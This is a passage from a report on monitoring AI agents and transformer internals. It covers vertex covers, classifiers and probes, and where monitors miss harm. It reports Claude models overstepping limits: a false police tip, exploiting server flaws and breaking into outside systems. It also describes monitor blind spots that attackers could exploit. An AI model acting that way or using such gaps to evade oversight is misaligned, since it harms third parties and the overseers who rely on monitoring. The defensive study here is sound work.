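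The 80% figure is only an illustration, but monitors do make mistakes often enough to matter. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could spot agents that secretly carried out a harmful task alongside an ordinary one. The best monitor gave a harmful run a higher suspicion score than a harmless one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models have since replaced that one. The 87% figure doesn't translate directly into a detection rate, which depends on how high the suspicion score must be to raise an alarm.

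### What a monitor has time to read

The vertex cover model lets one monitor watch any number of edges, but a real monitor may fall behind if its component is busy. In capacitated vertex cover, each monitor can handle only a limited number of edges, and the operator must assign every edge to a monitor at one of its ends.

With a limit of three edges each, {P, K, C, S} is still enough for the office assistant. The code runner's monitor takes P–C, K–C and C–D, the mail sender's takes P–S and F–S, and the other two divide the remaining edges between them. With a limit of two, four monitors can handle only eight edges, so the office needs a fifth. A monitor on the web reader works:

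| Monitor on | Edges assigned |
|---|---|
| Web reader (W) | W–P, W–K |
| Planner (P) | M–P, P–C |
| Memory (K) | M–K |
| Code runner (C) | K–C, C–D |
| Mail sender (S) | P–S, F–S |

Only one monitor now reads each edge's messages, even if both of the edge's components have monitors. The double coverage that made {P, K, C, S} the most accurate of the minimum covers disappears when monitors are at full capacity. Finding the smallest capacitated cover is NP-hard, but when all monitors cost the same, fast algorithms can find one that is at most twice the smallest size. Once the operator has chosen the components, checking whether their monitors can handle all the edges is an easy matching problem.

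The number of edges only roughly measures work, because monitors read messages and some edges carry far more than others. Commonly, a program reads every message and passes suspicious ones to a person. Suppose an office's components exchange 100,000 messages a day, nearly all harmless. A program that catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones produces about 1,000 alerts a day. If a reviewer has time for only 200 alerts, picked at random, a harmful message has a 16% chance of reaching the reviewer.

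A less sensitive program could do better. If it catches only 60% of harmful messages but flags just 0.2% of harmless ones, the reviewer can read all of the roughly 200 alerts, and the chance that the reviewer sees a given harmful message rises to 60%. The operator should choose the program's threshold based on how many alerts the reviewer has time to read, or have the program rank the alerts so that the reviewer reads the most suspicious first.

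Automated monitors also need computing power, which limits their use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes programs that screen what users ask its models and what the models answer. In tests, these programs cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing use by about 24%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a check that needs little computing power screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more intensive one. This design used a fortieth of the computing power needed to run an intensive check on everything.

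Screening in two stages, as Anthropic also did in its search of past test runs, saves most of the reading but can compound mistakes, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. If each stage catches 90% of the harm in what it checks, the two together catch 81%.

### Recording an interaction without noticing it

A monitor has to read messages as well as store them. Otherwise, a system can keep a complete record of harm for months before anyone finds it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes an example. It describes cases in which Claude models took actions they shouldn't have on real websites, such as submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has found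 had minimal real-world impact.

On 18 July, an automated test asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page about an unsolved murder had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) recounts that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description of the killer. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

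Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Philadelphia's police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records. The system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police called the delay unacceptable and, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip.

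Both ends of this exchange had a complete record of it, so the edge between the model and the website would have counted as covered twice. Yet nobody at either end knew what had happened for more than two months. The spam filter kept the false tip from misleading an investigation, but it didn't alert anyone who could have stopped the test.

An operator can estimate the chance of noticing a harmful exchange by multiplying three probabilities: that the system records the exchange, that a person or program reads the record, and that the reader recognises the harm. Even if the office assistant records everything, reviewers who read a random 5% of the records and recognise 80% of the harm they see have only a 4% chance of noticing a given harmful exchange. Noticing can also take a long time, since a reviewer who reads a random 1% of stored records every day has only about an even chance of reaching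 a particular one within 72 days. A reviewer who read the police tip and compared it with the model's written instructions might still have missed the harm, because the instructions didn't mention forms.

Anthropic also took months to notice the more serious incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest of the three it disclosed in July happened in April. Anthropic had run the models without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. It didn't find the transcripts of the fourth incident, from January, until August. Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

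To prevent harm that can't be undone, a monitor has to act before the exchange is complete. Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks flagged actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have stopped the police tip, because that test gave the model web access on purpose. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

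### Filters on a vertex cover of the internet

Computer scientists have tested vertex covers as a defence at a much larger scale than any system of AI agents in this report. Park and Lee (2001), in *On the Effectiveness of Route-Based Packet Filtering for Distributed DoS Attack Prevention*, simulated a defence against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. Attackers often forge the sender's address on each packet of data to hide where it came from. Park and Lee modelled the internet as a graph whose vertices are autonomous systems and whose edges are the connections between them. An autonomous system is a network run by a single organisation, such as an internet provider.

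A network's filter checks whether a packet could have arrived on a particular link if its stated address were genuine. Suppose traffic from network A to network B never passes through network X. If a packet that claims to come from A reaches the filter on its link from X, the address must be forged, and the filter discards the packet. But if the route from network Y passes through X, an attacker in X can use an address from Y, and the filter can't distinguish the forged packet from a genuine one.

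The graph of the internet in 1997 had 3,015 networks and 5,230 links. Park and Lee looked for a small vertex cover with the greedy method and with ten runs of a randomised factor-two algorithm, and kept the smallest result. It contained 18.9% of the networks, or about 570. With filters on those networks:

- An attacker in about 88% of networks couldn't get a packet with another network's address through to any target.
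- Forged packets could get through for only 4% of all pairs of attacking and target networks.
- When one did get through, the target could narrow its origin down to at most five networks.

Filters on a random 30% or even 50% of networks did worse than filters on the cover. In a simpler defence, each participating network checks only the traffic that starts inside it. That would have blocked forgeries from only the 18.9% of networks that took part. The results were similar on graphs from 1998 and 1999, when the internet had grown to 4,872 networks.

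The cover was small because the internet has hubs. Random graphs with the same numbers of networks and links needed covers about 2.5 times as large, and filters on them worked less well. On the real graph, expanding the set of filters to as much as five times the size of the cover only slightly improved how precisely a target could trace an attack. Even with filters on more than 90% of networks, hardly any network was safe from every forged packet.

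Park and Lee point out that a vertex cover is neither necessary nor sufficient for perfect filtering. A filter can catch only the forgeries that conflict with its routing information. The main results also assume that traffic between two networks always takes a single shortest route. When the simulation allowed several routes, more forged addresses looked plausible and the filters gradually became less effective.

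The simulation also gave each filter accurate information about routes, which real networks didn't have. The protocol that networks use to exchange routes describes how to reach a destination, but a filter needs to know which links a sender's traffic will use. Park and Lee left open how to provide this information efficiently. *Constructing Inter-Domain Packet Filters to Control IP Spoofing Based on BGP Updates*, a later paper that builds on their idea, describes the original filters as impractical because each one would have to know the routing decisions of every network on the internet.

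## Monitoring components inside a neural network

The components inside a single language model also pass information to one another, so an operator could look for a small vertex cover among them. These components exchange lists of numbers instead of messages, and almost any of them can influence almost any other.

### The graph of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component:

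- Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head works out how much weight to give the tokens before it, and copies information from those with the most weight.
- A feed-forward layer, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately, using many simple units called neurons.

Each component reads the vector, computes a result and adds it to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so a head in the first layer can directly influence the MLP in the last.

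GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers often use for such experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, which makes 156 components. If every possible influence counts as risky, an edge joins every two components except heads in the same layer, which work in parallel and can't receive each other's output. The components form 12,090 pairs, of which 12 × 66 = 792 are pairs of heads in the same layer, so the graph has 11,298 edges.

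Any two unmonitored components must therefore be heads in the same layer. The largest independent set is the 12 heads of one layer, and the minimum cover is the other 144 components. Full coverage leaves only about 8% of the components unmonitored. In a model with L layers, this share is slightly less than 1/L, so it shrinks as models get deeper.

The operator can instead treat the residual stream as a component. Every other component then interacts only with the stream, so the graph is a star and one monitor on the stream covers all 156 edges. The stream works like a gateway in a system of agents, except that it is already part of the network's design.

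Unlike a gateway, which passes on separate messages, the stream holds only a sum. If a layer's heads together raise one number in the stream by 3, one head may have added 3, or one may have added 5 and another −2. Reading the stream before and after each step would isolate the output of each MLP, but only the total for each layer's 12 heads.

Later components also receive only this sum, so the monitor has as much information as they do, but that information is hard to interpret. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (the numbers in each vector). Halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 MLPs that have written to the stream have a combined 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. The star needs only one monitor, but this difficulty makes it less plausible to assume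 that the monitor never misses harm in what it observes.

### Keeping only the edges that matter

Many of the 11,298 edges probably carry very little information. A head often works with only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions, so two heads can use separate parts of the stream and never interact. Researchers call the components and edges behind a particular behaviour a circuit. If an operator could find the few edges in the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour, a much smaller cover might be enough.

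Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with a method called ACDC. One of their tests used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small continues with a number above 17. The method has four steps:

1. Collect prompts that produce the behaviour, and similar "corrupted" prompts that don't.
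2. Start at the model's output and work backwards. For each edge into a component, replace the value that passes along it with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from the original ones. If the change is below a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently.
4. Repeat for every component until no edges remain to test.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. (The total is larger than 11,298 mainly because each head reads the stream in three ways, which ACDC counts as separate edges.) One monitor per edge is always enough, so covering this circuit takes at most 68 monitors, fewer than half of the 144 needed for full coverage.

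Other behaviours need far more edges. In the indirect object identification task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit that researchers mapped by hand for this task has 1,041 edges.

ACDC also tends to miss components that make the correct answer less likely. This could matter for safety, since a component that suppresses a harmful answer might be the one to monitor. Its results depend heavily on the threshold and on how one measures the change.

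A circuit can reproduce more or less of a model's behaviour depending on how it is tested. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must predict D. In one test, they kept only the edges that ACDC had selected. In the other, they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test, so the discarded edges can carry much of the behaviour.

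A monitor on the sending component would observe those extra edges anyway, but a cover of the selected edges may put the monitor on the receiving component instead, which leaves the sender's other edges unobserved. So the selected circuit doesn't satisfy the assumption that all risky edges are known.

Attribution graphs, a newer method, use smaller units called features, which often correspond to a concept people can recognise. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a replacement for a model's MLPs that is made up of features. For a single prompt, they draw a graph of the active features and how strongly each one directly affects later ones.

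Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of vertices by a factor of ten while reducing the explained behaviour by only 20%, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of vertices and tens of thousands of edges. With 300 vertices and 20,000 edges, a cover would need at least 77 monitors, because 76 vertices can touch at most 19,874 edges. Another prompt would have a different graph and might need a different cover.

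The graph may also misrepresent how the original model works. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but the two models may still compute that output in different ways.

The graphs also leave out how features affect which tokens an attention head attends to. They show what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token. If an attack worked by redirecting a head's attention, the graph would be missing some of the edges the attack used.

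### Backup components

If an operator disables the components behind a harmful behaviour whenever a monitor raises an alarm, other components may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one layer's attention heads at a time while a 7-billion-parameter model recalled facts. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, changes in later components restored about 70% of the lost score for the model's preferred answer.

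*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple example of how to measure self-repair. If an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct answer but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up for about 0.3.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger case in GPT-2 Small. On the task with Mary and John, three heads help write the correct name. The model normally scores that name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate.

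They also proved that a backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. For example, suppose a primary component adds 1 to a score, and its backup adds 1 minus whatever the primary added. While the primary works, the backup adds 0, so removing the backup changes nothing, just as removing an irrelevant component changes nothing. The two differ only after the primary is removed, when the backup adds 1 and the irrelevant component still adds 0.

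An analyst who tests one component at a time in the intact model could therefore leave backups out of the graph. Gong and colleagues remove the primary heads first and then measure how much more each remaining head matters. Their method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the analyst must already know which heads are primary. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, their method's score fell to about 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

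Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup components don't switch on at all. In four models, they varied the strength of the signal in one or two key neurons that helped the model judge statements true or false, and measured the response of 81 units that the signal could reach. For 68 of them, the response was roughly proportional to the signal, and 52 of those 68 pushed against the key neurons even in the intact model. Weakening the key neurons also weakens this opposition, which looks like backups repairing the damage.

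The backup in the example above also works this way, since it follows the same rule whether or not the primary is present. On this account, the edges were always there and the analyst overlooked them. The model's weights also partly predict which of these links are strong, so an analyst might be able to look for backups without disabling anything. The main experiments cover only true-or-false answers, although seven heads in GPT-2 Small followed the same pattern on the task with Mary and John.

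Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after whole circuits were removed from four models, a search for replacements found none that worked well. The search could have missed a backup spread over many edges.

A monitor that only observes doesn't trigger any compensation. Compensation becomes a problem when the operator disables a component and expects the rest of the model to behave as before. If backups switch on, the graph is not fixed, as the model assumes. If Ahmad and his colleagues are right, the graph stays the same, but the operator was wrong to assume that all its edges were known.

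### Circuits that vary with the prompt

Even without any intervention, a circuit found with one set of prompts may not be the one the model uses for another prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares 1,000 examples of the same task in different wordings and finds that the models use different circuits for different templates. Because a request can be worded in endless ways, it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. This is a particular problem for security, because an attacker can choose the wording.

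Some of the variation may come from the search method. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task from five small models, using common and rare tokens. The circuits had different edges but worked about equally well on one another's inputs. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens selected different edges. Each model seems to have many interchangeable routes, and each search finds only some of them. A cover of one circuit may therefore leave another route unobserved.

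Circuits vary less from input to input when they are made of larger components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined six tasks in five models and defined the circuit for each input as the top 10% of components. When the components were attention heads and MLPs, a median of 88.6% of a circuit's components appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's inputs. When they were individual neurons, the median was 3.9%.

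However, the heads and MLPs weren't specific to a task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The neurons were much more specific. An operator therefore has to choose between monitoring general-purpose components, which take part in much of the model's harmless work, and specific neurons, where the relevant ones differ from one input to the next. The selection also depends on the search method, since two methods agreed on only 23% of the heads and MLPs that either one selected.

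*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) provides some evidence that a core set of features recurs across prompts. In graphs for 100 prompts, the features that best predicted a concept, such as toxicity, appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, even though the rest of the graphs varied. Monitoring for a concept may therefore be easier than monitoring a fixed list of edges.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

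Before finding a vertex cover, the operator also has to decide what the vertices are. Researchers think models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Two neurons can represent three concepts if concept A corresponds to the values (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). A monitor that reads −0.5 on the first neuron can't distinguish B from C without also reading the second. If a dangerous concept is spread over thousands of neurons, it resembles a hyperedge with thousands of members, and a monitor on any one of them would reveal little. This violates two assumptions of the vertex cover model, that each danger involves a pair of components and that monitoring one of the pair is enough.

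Features are meant to be better vertices, but their number depends on researchers' choices. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained replacements with between 300,000 and 30 million features. The same model can therefore have graphs of very different sizes, and no single number of vertices is correct.

The residual stream doesn't divide naturally into components either. Rotating its coordinates and adjusting the model's weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but a monitor on the stream's tenth coordinate would then measure something different.

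### Probes

Google and Anthropic have built internal monitors for their models using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. These monitors are not designed to cover a circuit's edges.

A probe on the residual stream is like the single monitor at the centre of the star, but it only needs to detect one kind of content and doesn't have to identify the components that produced it. It takes little extra compute because the model has already calculated the activations.

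*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the model with 156 components, a probe that read the stream after the sixth layer would receive the summed outputs of the first 78 components. It would miss all 2,607 edges among the later 78, which are 23% of all edges. Such a probe can work only if harmful content is already recognisable by the middle of the model.

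The probes were compared with language models that read the text of each request. The overall error in this table gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

| Classifier | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.41% | 41.76% |
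| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99.13% | 47.56% |

The selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash in overall error at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed about twice as many of the disguised attacks. The simple linear probe missed almost every long attack because it averages its score over the whole prompt. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, barely changed by the request. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average for every ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, which here would be 10.

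Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of requests the probe was least certain about gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

A probe can stop more attacks when it reads more of a model's layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe on all the layers of a Claude model as the low-compute first check in a two-stage system. About 1.4% of recorded attempts to get information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons succeeded against the probe, and more succeeded when it read fewer layers.

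Even a probe that reads all layers needs little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

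The probe's judgements also overlapped less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' judgements did with each other. A probe is therefore a useful second monitor even when another monitor already reads the same conversation, so the final system combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier.

Google's and Anthropic's results fit earlier evidence from *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), in which probes on one layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B outperformed several language models used as monitors. Those tests were preliminary, and a good test score doesn't show what a probe has learned to detect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites evidence that a monitor can rank attacks above harmless cases 99.8% of the time without identifying the malicious content. Such a monitor might rely on something that happened to accompany the attacks in the test data,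 such as an unusual format, and fail when an attacker changes it.

Probes can also go out of date when a developer updates the model. Even if the graph of components and possible connections stays the same, the activations change, so the weights that the probe learned may no longer fit. The operator therefore has to test the probe again after each update.
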